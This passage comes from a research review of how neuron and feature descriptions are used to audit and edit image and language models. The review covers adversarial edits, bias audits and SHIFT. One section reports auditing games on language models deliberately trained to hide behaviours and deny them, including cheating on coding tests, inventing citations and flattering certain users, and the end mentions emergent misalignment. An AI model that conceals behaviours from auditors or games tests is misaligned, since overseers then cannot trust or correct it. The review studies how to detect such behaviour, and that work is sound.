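A comparison of groups can tolerate more errors than an edit, because someone removing particular neurons can't rely on errors averaging out. Random errors mix the groups together and make a real difference look smaller. In the invented example, the difference in average importance between flagged and unflagged units would appear less than half its true size, but it would still have the correct sign.

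### Building images that fool a classifier

Mu and Andreas used descriptions to find inputs that a model gets wrong. They studied the last hidden layer of a scene classifier, where each neuron has one weight for each class. A large positive weight means activating the neuron pushes the classifier towards that class. Their method describes each neuron with a logical formula, and for several classes they read the formulas for the neurons with the largest weights. They looked for concepts that should not have counted in favour of the class, then edited images to add or remove those concepts.

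One neuron that contributed to an image classifier's "clean room" answer also responded to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the classifier changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron contributed to the answer "swimming hole" and responded to water that isn't blue. Making the water in a picture blue changed the classifier's answer to "grotto".

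The water edit also fooled several other classifiers trained on the same photographs, so it probably exploited a bias in the data. The igloo edit worked only on the original classifier, where it was fairly reliable across different igloo sizes and positions, as long as the igloo wasn't too small. An edit that turned a street into a "fire escape" was less reliable.

They did the same with the model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. It correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. In one of its neurons, the word "nobody" in the second sentence counted as evidence of contradiction. When the researchers changed that sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model incorrectly labeled the pair a contradiction, although the first sentence neither proves nor rules out the second.

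The procedure has a describing step, a filter and a test. It isn't purely black-box, because choosing neurons requires the model's weights. A wrong formula does little harm, since the edited image will probably fail to change the model's answer and the researcher can try another. A missing concept is a greater problem, because nobody will think to build the corresponding image. Mu and Andreas made their examples by hand, so the examples show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

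Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment with descriptions from MILAN. They chose a neuron whose description mentioned both animals and vehicles and which had strong connections to several classes, including "amphibian". When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, the classifier labeled the picture "amphibian". MILAN's descriptions are free text, so descriptions don't have to be logical formulas to be used this way. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) has since improved the search for such formulas.

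Mu and Andreas also tested whether neurons that are easier to describe are better for the model, by correlating each neuron's IoU with the model's accuracy on inputs that activate the neuron. The correlation was positive in the scene classifier (0.31) but strongly negative in the sentence model (−0.60), probably because the formulas for the sentence model could mention only simple features such as particular words, parts of speech and the overlap between sentences. A neuron that fits such a formula well is probably using a shortcut. A high IoU is therefore not a reason to trust what a neuron contributes.

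They warn against treating a description as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, or the lack of a description as proof that it doesn't.

### Describing and removing CLIP's attention heads

Rott Shaham and colleagues cited three works as applications of neuron description, but the citations support a looser claim, because only the MILAN paper describes existing neurons from their inputs.

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) studies versions of CLIP whose image half is a vision transformer. In these models, the list of numbers that represents an image is a sum of contributions from each layer, and an attention layer's contribution is a sum over its heads. The researchers could compare each contribution directly with CLIP's representation of a sentence.

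The researchers first worked out which layers contribute most. Replacing the direct contributions of all the feed-forward layers with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 1 to 3 percentage points. Doing the same to the attention layers made little difference until the last four were replaced. The researchers therefore described only the heads in those four layers, a total of 64 heads in one of the models.

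Their method, TextSpan, starts with a large pool of general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it follows these steps:

1. Record the head's contribution, *c*, to the representation of each of many images.
2. For each sentence in the pool, calculate the dot product of its representation, *r*, with every *c*. Select the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Subtract the part of each contribution that lies along the selected sentence, which is (*c* · *r* / *r* · *r*) *r*. Do the same to the other sentences.
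4. Repeat with what is left, until there are enough sentences.

The subtraction prevents the method from selecting five sentences that say the same thing, because once it has removed one sentence's contribution, a close paraphrase explains little of what remains.

Many heads had a recognisable role. The sentences for one included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so the researchers named it "shapes". Others had sentences about colours, numbers of objects, or places such as parks and subway stations.

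They used these roles to make CLIP rely less on backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset tests whether a model can tell waterbirds from land birds, including when a waterbird appears on land or a land bird on water. Removing heads associated with the background raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst) from 48% to 73%.

The edit follows the template closely, but the description step differs. An attention head isn't a unit in the usual sense, and TextSpan needs the model's internal structure to separate one head's contribution from the rest. TextSpan describes what the head adds to the representation, which is closer to what an editor needs than a list of inputs that activate the head. The description still leaves out indirect effects, where one layer's output changes what a later layer does.

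The filter depends on a person interpreting the selected sentences. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that summarising these sentences takes a lot of manual work and is often inconclusive. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, finds the heads without descriptions. It measures how much each head contributes to the choice between the two classes, using only images in which the background conflicts with the bird. Heads that contribute more to the model's mistakes than to its correct answers probably encode the background, and those with the opposite pattern probably encode the bird.

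Yeo and colleagues replace the output of the background heads with its average, and strengthen the part of the bird heads' output that distinguishes the two kinds of bird. They report a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over earlier methods that don't retrain the model. They interpret the heads after selecting them and find that the interpretations fit the roles their method had assigned, so they use the descriptions to check the selection rather than to make it.

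This avoids missing a head because of a poor description, but it requires someone to know about the bias in advance and to have images labelled by background. The researchers also tested a version in which CLIP predicts those labels. An auditor who doesn't yet know about the bias would still need some way to discover it, such as reading descriptions.

### Starting from the concepts

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) is about concept bottlenecks, which are layers where each unit stands for a concept that a person or a language model named in advance. The classifier must base its answer on these units alone. This reverses the order of neuron description, which starts with an existing unit and then finds words for it.

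Suppose a classifier for waterbirds uses three concepts, and answers "waterbird" if the following score is above 1 (the numbers are invented):

score = 2 × "webbed feet" + 1 × "flat bill" + 1.5 × "water in the background"

For a land bird photographed beside a lake, the three units return 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The score is 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.35 = 1.75, so the classifier mislabels the bird. An editor can see the cause from the units' names and delete the last term, which lowers the score to 0.4 and corrects the label.

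This works only if each unit responds only to the feature it is named after. Webbed feet usually appear near water, so the "webbed feet" unit may have learned to respond partly to water. If it returns 0.6 for the same photograph, the background still affects the score through this unit. The score after the edit is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, and the classifier still predicts "waterbird".

Oikarinen and colleagues count the directions used in concept bottlenecks as units, so researchers can test the names of these directions with the same metrics they use for neuron descriptions. A test of the "webbed feet" unit would compare its activations with whether webbed feet are present, and should include photographs of water without webbed feet and of webbed feet away from water.

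## Auditing a model by searching its neuron descriptions

The simplest audit of this kind is to search a model's neuron descriptions for words on a worrying topic, then inspect the neurons that match. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al.) uses MILAN in this way to test whether blurring the faces in training images stops a model from learning to detect faces.

### Face neurons in models trained on blurred faces

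Some researchers blur every face in a photograph collection before training a model on it, to keep information about particular people out of the model. The makers of a blurred version of ImageNet had released classifiers trained on it. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe some of the convolutional units in each of 12 of these classifiers, and the same units in versions trained on unblurred photographs.

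They then searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and looked at the exemplars of every matching neuron. This check was necessary because these words also fit animals. The exemplars contained only unblurred images, so they could show whether a neuron responds to a clear face.

The ordinary models had 213 neurons selective for human faces, about 18 per model, and the models trained on blurred images had 142, about 12 per model. Blurring reduced the number found by a third. Several of the neurons in the blurred models also seemed to prefer certain groups. One responded mainly to women's faces and another mainly to Asian faces, though neither did so exclusively.

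A model can learn to detect clear faces from images of blurred ones, possibly because a blurred face still has hair, ears and shoulders around it. A neuron that learned to respond to those features would probably respond to a clear face too.

The audit is good evidence that blurring does not keep face detectors out of a model, since a few confirmed neurons are enough to show this. It provides much less evidence about the models' decisions. Hernandez and colleagues did not remove the face neurons or measure the neurons' effect on the classifiers' answers, and most ImageNet classes are objects and animals. A neuron that responds to faces in general can't identify anyone, so the audit doesn't show whether the models hold information about particular people.

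The size of the reduction is also uncertain. MILAN learned from descriptions of neurons in networks trained on ordinary photographs. If face neurons in the blurred models respond less cleanly, MILAN may describe more of them as "people" or "animals". The search would not match those descriptions, so it would undercount the face neurons in the blurred models.

### When a search finds nothing

The main objection to auditing by search is that finding no matching description does not show that the feature is absent. If the search had found no face neurons in the blurred models, there might have been none, but MILAN might also have described face neurons badly, or the list of search words might have been too short. Several neurons could also have represented faces together without any of them responding clearly to faces alone. Hernandez and colleagues call MILAN's descriptions partial and potentially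 noisy, and say that they do not replace formal verification or careful expert review.

To find neurons that searching the descriptions missed, an auditor can also search by activation, as FeatureFinder does with labelled texts. The auditor would run photographs with and without faces through the model and list the neurons that respond more strongly to faces, whatever their descriptions.

Researchers can also estimate how much an audit misses by planting features in models and counting how many the audit finds. Suppose *p* is the probability, before the audit, that a model has a certain kind of problem, and *s* is the share of such problems that the audit finds. If the audit never reports a problem that isn't there, the probability that the model has the problem after an audit that finds nothing is

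*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the model has a problem, and the audit finds nothing. The probability falls to about 9% if the audit finds 90% of problems, but only to 44% if it finds 20%. This detection rate, *s*, is measured on planted problems, so the calculation is accurate only to the extent that they resemble natural ones.

### Describing the model's answer instead of a neuron

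An auditor who cares about a model's decisions can apply the same methods to its output. Rott Shaham and colleagues did this with ResNet-152, treating its output for one class as the unit to describe. They gave MAIA the class name and let it use its usual tools to create images and read the probability the classifier assigned to that class. MAIA had to find images of the class that received relatively low probabilities, or a subset of the class that received clearly higher ones.

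This requires no access to the model's inner activations, so an outside auditor could do it with any classifier that reports probabilities. It also avoids the question of whether the model uses the neuron, because the unit being described is the model's answer.

Rott Shaham and colleagues give example results for some of the ImageNet classes. For a few, such as "flagpole", MAIA found that the classifier behaved much the same on all the images MAIA tried. They describe the experiment as exploratory and say it reveals only broad categories of failure. They do not report how often the classifier fails in each category, and they did not test MAIA on classifiers with known biases. The "flagpole" result could therefore mean that the classifier has no bias for that class or that MAIA did not try images that would reveal one.

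### SAIA and models with known biases

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) supplied this missing test in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, SAIA, looks for visual attributes that a model relies on to recognise something. For example, a model might rely on flowers to recognise a vase. Like MAIA, SAIA starts by proposing attributes and testing them on generated and edited images, but it also tests its conclusion before accepting it.

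For this test, a separate copy of a language model writes two sets of prompts for an image generator, one for images of the object with the attribute and one for images of the object without it. If the audited model's average scores for the two sets are too close together, SAIA examines the images that contradicted its prediction and starts another round. In one run, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings, but revised this conclusion because the highest scores went to images of a child interacting with the bear.

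The agent can run for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 kinds of known bias. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. For example, a bus detector that relies on colour returns its full score for a red bus and a reduced score for any other bus. Other models rely on an object's material, its setting, or the age or gender of the person using it. Some have unusual biases, such as a preference for aprons worn by men, which an agent could not find by guessing common stereotypes.

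SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from a one-pass method based on MILAN, from an agent based on MAIA, and from the best of ten runs of that agent. The predictions also improved from round to round. But SAIA uses almost the same test to revise its conclusions, so this measure favours SAIA.

In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 compared two candidate descriptions of each bias with the true one and chose the closer in meaning. When the biases were strong, it chose SAIA's description over those of the other methods in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. SAIA therefore seems only slightly better. It also did worse on the unusual biases, probably because the language model behind it is predisposed toward the common ones.

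Another ten models relied on two attributes. Five needed both, for example that a bench be wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in 80% of these models. The other five needed only one of the two, and SAIA identified both in 20%. The agent based on MAIA never identified both. Five models of each kind are too few for precise rates.

Suppose a detector gives high scores to benches that are either wooden or on a beach. SAIA proposes "wooden" and compares wooden benches with metal benches in parks. The scores differ as predicted, so it stops without testing a metal bench on a beach. An auditor who accepted this result would correctly report the bias toward wooden benches but miss the bias toward benches on beaches. Li and colleagues think SAIA stops too early in such cases.

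SAIA also found apparent biases in two widely used models. CLIP seems to recognise teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and scientists by traditional laboratories. YOLOv8, which Li and colleagues studied as an object detector for driving, appears to rely on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and it gives higher scores to cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

The pedestrian result could matter for safety, because people also cross roads where there is no crosswalk. But it comes from comparing scores on generated images, so it does not measure how many pedestrians the detector misses on real streets. A picture of someone on a crosswalk may also show the person from closer up or with fewer obstructions, so an auditor would need to compare photographs in which the pedestrians are equally large and visible. Li and colleagues intend SAIA to find such dependencies and leave users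 to judge whether they are harmful.

### Language models trained to hide a behaviour

Anyone auditing a language model can ask it questions, so descriptions of its features are useful only if they help the auditor find something that questioning would miss. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and auditors try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training measures success. That result doesn't show how much any single tool contributed, and the researchers couldn't repeat the game with people who already knew the answer.

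Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made such games repeatable by replacing the teams with a language model agent and creating 56 models for it to audit. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour by teaching it through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, and using one of two methods to train the model not to admit it.

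The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the audited model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

One of the tools used features from a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had published for the original Llama model. The tool ran 50 general questions through the audited model and listed the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme, since these were probably noise. The agent could read what the remaining features represented without thinking of a search word.

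With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding the autoencoder tool made little difference for any of the four types of model. The most effective tool, which reached 58.0%, used another language model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, and did not read activations.

The features did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder tool. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. However, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with each of three other tools. This model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used while developing their tools, so the results may be better than they would be on a new model.

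In other cases, the tool found relevant features but the agent failed to use them effectively. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The tool listed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

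Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or changed activations helped the agent find this. Probably none of the 50 general questions came from someone claiming to work there, so features related to the behaviour would have stayed inactive. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. Goodfire had trained the autoencoder on a model without these behaviours, so it may also have lacked suitable features for some of them.

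These experiments provide values of *s* for the formula above. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, then checks all ten guesses and correctly rejects every one, that probability falls only to about 33% for the easiest type and 44% for the hardest.

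A more capable agent might use the same features better, which would raise these rates. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because this kind of narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of the model.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested feature descriptions on behaviours that models had developed by themselves. They built a system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected responses to ordinary users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that returns random numbers. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

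Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether descriptions help an auditor predict the results of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by 15 or less. The researchers left out edits with effects in between.

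In one version of the test, Claude could also look up sparse autoencoder features. Each lookup covered up to 32 tokens and returned machine-written descriptions of the 15 most active features at each token. Claude could make five lookups, so it could read up to 2,400 descriptions before answering.

The descriptions did not improve Claude's predictions for either of the two models tested. Two other tools that turn activations into text did not help either, and the results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude did use the tools, but while they sometimes gave it useful evidence, in other cases they misled it or left out what mattered, and these effects cancelled out.

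Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually identified both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never produced a statement that one caused the other. One of the other two tools produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. In the example above, features for variable names and number ranges could be active whether or not the names caused the mistake.

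This gap between what a neuron encodes and how the model uses it also appears when researchers intervene on single neurons. Claude knew the suspected cause in advance, so the test did not measure whether descriptions can alert an auditor to a problem nobody suspected. An auditor who already suspects the names "max" and "min" can change them and run the model again. Descriptions would be more useful for suggesting which edits to try, but this experiment did not test that.

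### Comparing two models by their features

Comparing two models can help an auditor who does not know what to search for. If a company trains an existing model further, the auditor can look for features that changed and examine only those. In a study by Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent compared a language model's activations before and after additional training. It identified the subject of that training more accurately than methods that could only prompt the model.

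The face audit compared models by counting the neurons in each whose descriptions matched the same words. This works for a broad topic, but differences in wording can look like differences between models. If MILAN describes a neuron as "faces" in one model and a similar neuron as "people" in the other, the search will count only the first.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, avoid this by matching features before describing them. They compare a language model with a version that has also learned to process images. They continue training the language model's sparse autoencoder on the activations of the image-reading version. Each feature keeps its position in the list, so feature 500 of the old autoencoder should correspond to feature 500 of the new one. The researchers checked this correspondence separately.

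The researchers compare each feature's old and new directions in the model's internal representation using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction has not changed and 0 if the two are at right angles. They then narrow down the features in three steps:

1. Keep the quarter of features whose directions changed most, and drop any that are inactive on images.
2. Keep those that are active more often on questions about the topic of interest than on general questions about images.
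3. Replace the questions with neutral ones, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", and keep the features that stay active.

The second step requires a difference of at least 5 percentage points and an odds ratio of at least 3. Suppose a feature is active on 9% of tokens in questions about spatial relations and 2% in general questions. The difference is 7 points, and the odds ratio is (0.09 / 0.91) / (0.02 / 0.98), or about 4.8, so the feature passes. The third step removes features that respond to a word such as "left" in the question instead of to the position of objects in the image. About 60% of the features tested for spatial relations passed this step.

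For PaliGemma 2, this method reduced about 416,000 features to 1,400 related to spatial relations. Batra and colleagues also used it to find 1,061 features related to unsafe requests. GPT-4o-mini then described the selected features from the examples that activated them most, and the researchers briefly reviewed the descriptions. One description, that a feature responds to the direction things face, had an F1 score of 0.8 on new examples. Because the features are selected before they are described, a bad description can mislead a reader but can't cause a feature to be left out.

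To test whether the comparison improved the selection, the researchers removed features and measured the change in accuracy. Removing a feature chosen by the full method lowered accuracy on related spatial questions by 12.3 percentage points on average, and on general questions by only 0.1. Removing features chosen only by how often they were active on spatial questions lowered accuracy on general questions by 25.9 points. Many of those features evidently mattered for much more than spatial relations, and an auditor who skipped the comparison could easily have mistaken them for specialised ones.

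Like FeatureFinder, the method needs examples of the topic. The first step keeps a quarter of the features even if training barely changed any of them, and it does so before checking whether they respond to images. The comparison can also miss problems that both models share. If the original language model already associated nurses with women, for example, learning to process images might hardly change the direction of the feature responsible, and the first step would discard it.

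## Editing a model by removing described neurons

Descriptions can give an editor a list of neurons that might be causing a fault, but the editor still has to test what removing them does. A careful edit therefore has five steps:

1. Select the neurons whose descriptions mention the unwanted feature.
2. Remove each one alone, measure how far accuracy falls on ordinary data, and put it back.
3. Rank the neurons by that fall and remove them one after another, starting with the least harmful.
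4. Stop according to a rule chosen in advance.
5. Run a control that removes neurons chosen without descriptions.

If *A* is the accuracy of the whole model and *A*₋ᵢ its accuracy without neuron *i*, the harm of removing the neuron is *A* − *A*₋ᵢ. A negative value means the model is more accurate without it. When neurons carry the same information, as in the spam filter, the harm of removing several together isn't the sum of their individual harms, so the editor has to measure accuracy again after every removal.

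The stopping rule matters because someone editing a model often has no data that expose the fault. Researchers who use such data to find the best stopping point will report a larger gain than someone without the data could expect.

### An image classifier that reads labels

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* tests this procedure on a deliberately created fault. Other researchers had found that a model trained on images and text could mistake an apple for an iPod if someone wrote "iPod" on it. To imitate this, Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 classifier on 1,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. Half the images had the correct class name written in the top-left corner, so the classifier could learn to read the name instead of recognising the object.

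They then tested the classifier on 1,000 new images, each with a randomly chosen class name written in it. It classified 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.9% when the test images had no misleading text. The text lowered its accuracy by 11.1 percentage points.

MILAN described 1,024 neurons, and the descriptions of 300 of them contained "text", "word" or "letter". Hernandez and colleagues ranked these 300 neurons by how much harm removing each one did on images held out from the training data, then removed them in that order.

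| Neurons removed | Number | Accuracy on misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.8% |
| Text neurons, stopping at the best result on misleading text | 13 | 63.7% |
| Text neurons, stopping by accuracy on held-out training images | 8 | 61.9% |
| Neurons with any description, ranked in the same way | varied | less than 59.8% |

Removing 13 neurons recovered 4.9 of the 11.1 points lost, or 44%, but the researchers needed the misleading images to know that 13 was a good place to stop. Without those images, an editor could remove neurons until accuracy on the held-out images starts a lasting decline. Under this rule, the editor would remove 8 neurons and recover 3.1 points, or 28% of the loss. This is the fairer estimate of what the procedure can do. It amounts to 31 more correct answers on 1,000 images, and it comes from one trained model.

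The control used the same ranking on all the neurons and gained less than one point. Removing any neurons the model can spare would therefore not have helped as much, so the descriptions did pick out neurons that were more relevant to the fault.

The effect of removing text neurons does not show that MILAN's descriptions were accurate in detail. Text neurons may be more common in certain layers or may activate more often than other neurons, and either difference could change the effect of removing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses a stricter control in a study of how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For each set of features they removed, the researchers also tested removing 20 other sets of the same size with similar activation frequency and strength. In one task, removing nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100%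 to 18.4%, while removing a matched set instead left it at 93.6% on average. Someone editing a model could use the same kind of control to test a repair.

The way Hernandez and colleagues ranked the neurons may explain why so much of the fault remained. About half of the held-out images had the correct class name on them, and neurons that detect text help on those images. Removing the text neurons that the classifier relied on most would therefore look harmful, so they would end up late in the ranking. The stopping rule has the same problem, since accuracy on these images should fall as the classifier loses its ability to detect text. An editor who already suspects that text is causing the fault could rank the neurons using only images without text.

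Errors in the descriptions also passed more easily into the edit than into the face audit, where the researchers looked at the exemplars of every matching neuron. They describe no such check for the edit. The ranking protects against removing a neuron that matters on ordinary images, whatever its description. But if MILAN described a text neuron as, say, "signs", the ranking doesn't recover it, and the neuron stays in the model.

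### A dog classifier that relies on backgrounds

The editor can also choose which neurons to keep. Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA do this for a ResNet-18 trained to recognise four breeds of dog. In the training images, each breed usually appeared against one kind of background. The classifier's accuracy was 0.731 on test images that changed these pairings.

The classifier's final layer had 512 neurons. To reduce the number that MAIA had to examine, the researchers fitted a new classifier to their activations with ℓ₁ regularisation, which minimises

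prediction error + *λ* Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|,

where *w*ⱼ are the weights on the neurons. The second term penalises every non-zero weight, so a larger *λ* leaves fewer neurons in use. They increased *λ* until 50 remained.

MAIA then experimented on each of the 50 neurons. The researchers told it that the model classified dogs, and they explained how a neuron that is selective for one breed differs from one that depends on a spurious feature, but they did not say that the spurious feature was the background. MAIA often tested all four breeds in several settings, and if a neuron's exemplars all had the same background, it tested whether the background was activating the neuron. It judged 22 neurons to be selective for a breed. The researchers fitted a new classifier to those 22, without regularisation and using only images with the original pairings.

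For comparison, they also fitted classifiers to small balanced sets of 320 images, in which backgrounds no longer gave away the breed.

| Neurons used | Number | Data for fitting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, original classifier | 512 | original pairings | 0.731 |
| Chosen by regularisation | 50 | original pairings | 0.779 |
| Random choice from those 50 | 22 | original pairings | 0.705 |
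| Chosen by regularisation | 22 | original pairings | 0.757 |
| Chosen by MAIA from the 50 | 22 | original pairings | 0.837 |
| Chosen by regularisation, with *λ* tuned | 147 | balanced | 0.830 |
| Chosen by regularisation | 22 | balanced | 0.865 |

Using fewer neurons is not enough to improve the classifier, since 100 random sets of 22 averaged 0.705, with a spread of 0.05. The random choice is also the cleanest comparison with MAIA, because the researchers refitted both classifiers in the same way.

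Regularisation on the original pairings tests whether a standard statistical method could have found equally good neurons. Cutting the neurons from 50 to 22 this way lowered accuracy from 0.779 to 0.757. The method selects neurons that predict the breed, and in these images a neuron that detects the background predicts the breed very well. MAIA could generate images that broke the link between breed and background. Part of MAIA's lead over regularisation could come from the refitting, though, because the researchers did not refit the regularised classifier without the penalty.

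MAIA's choice of neurons did about as well as tuning *λ* on 320 balanced images, but not as well as using those images to choose 22 neurons. Someone who can get a few hundred balanced images therefore has little reason to run an agent on 50 neurons. But making a balanced set requires knowing that backgrounds are the problem, and MAIA had to find that out.

Conditions were favourable for MAIA because Stable Diffusion had generated the dog pictures in the dataset, and MAIA used a slightly later version of it to make its test images. The result also comes from only one classifier.

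Keeping a list of approved neurons changes what happens when the search misses one. In the text experiment, missed neurons stayed in the model and could keep causing errors. Here the new classifier ignores any neuron that MAIA doesn't approve, so missing a breed detector lowers accuracy somewhat but doesn't make the classifier rely on the background again. This kind of list is better for an editor who is more concerned about the fault than about ordinary accuracy.

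### SHIFT and the biographies of nurses and professors

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed SHIFT, a method for editing classifiers built on language models. They tested it on the task of telling professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training example right by using gender alone.

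SHIFT measures the effects of features before anyone describes them. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on many parts of it. For each feature, they estimated

effect = *m*(*x* with *a* = 0) − *m*(*x*),

where *a* is the feature's activation on biography *x* and *m* is the classifier's error on the correct label. Removing every feature in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients, taken at ten points between the feature's actual activation and zero. Only 67 features had effects large enough to keep.

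The researchers then interpreted each of the 67 features by hand. They looked at the texts that activated it most and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it, so they had evidence about both its inputs and its effects. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promote language associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the original biographies.

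They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Needs balanced data | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
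| Original classifier | no | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | no | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | no | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | no | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen by effect on gender | yes | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 features chosen by effect on gender | yes | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | yes | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

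SHIFT removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender, and further training on the biased biographies brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. The further training helped because, with the gender features gone, the classifier could reduce its errors mainly by making better use of the remaining information, which was mostly about professions.

This is a much larger repair than MILAN's, partly because of the choice of units. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Crowd workers rated interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100, giving an average of 81.5 to the 30 features with the largest effects on this task and 36.0 to the corresponding neurons. Even when neurons were chosen using balanced data, removing them worked less well than SHIFT, so neurons were worse units to remove as well as harder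 to describe.

Human judgement appears to have worked well compared with choosing features by their effect on gender. It gave the same profession accuracy and a higher worst-group accuracy, without using the balanced data. However, each method removed 55 features from the same set of 67, so at least 43 of the removed features had to be the same. Marks and colleagues do not report the result of removing 55 at random, which would show how much of the gain came from the judgements and how much from cutting the classifier down to 12 features.

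The researchers who judged the features also knew that the bias was about gender, because they had built it into the data. In principle, SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, since a judge only has to decide whether a feature is relevant to being a nurse or a professor. But judges who did not expect a gender bias might have kept some features that these researchers removed.

SHIFT can remove only what the autoencoders capture. Marks and colleagues found that their autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activations. If that remainder contains some information about gender, nobody can read or remove it as a feature.

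### Replacing the human judge

Interpreting 67 features by hand is practical, but larger models may require interpreting many more. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeats SHIFT with a language model as the judge, on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. Removing the selected features improved the biased classifiers for both models.

The judge made less difference than one might expect. It found most of the selected features interpretable, and scores with and without its filter had a correlation of 0.81. Since the paper compares autoencoders, this means that mostly the same ones did well either way. Selecting features by their effect seems to have already excluded many that the judge would have rejected, though the judge may still have prevented some bad removals.

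*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses a version of SHIFT that leaves out judgement. It ranks features by their effect on gender accuracy, using balanced data. It then tries removing between 1 and 200 of them and chooses the number that gives the best profession accuracy on separate data. This still reduced the classifier's reliance on gender. The method needs no descriptions, but it requires the labelled examples that SHIFT was designed to do without.

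### Removing directions during training

An editor can also intervene during training, before the fault develops. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They find and interpret directions in a language model's internal representation, then remove those that stand for unwanted concepts while fine-tuning the model on a new task.

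Removing a direction from a representation means subtracting the part of the representation that lies along it, as TextSpan does with sentences. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the representation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). During fine-tuning, the model can't use the removed directions to do better on the training examples, so it has to learn the task from what remains of the representation.

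One test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Without changing the training data, the researchers removed the chosen directions, which reduced these answers about tenfold and did not make the model worse at the task it was learning.

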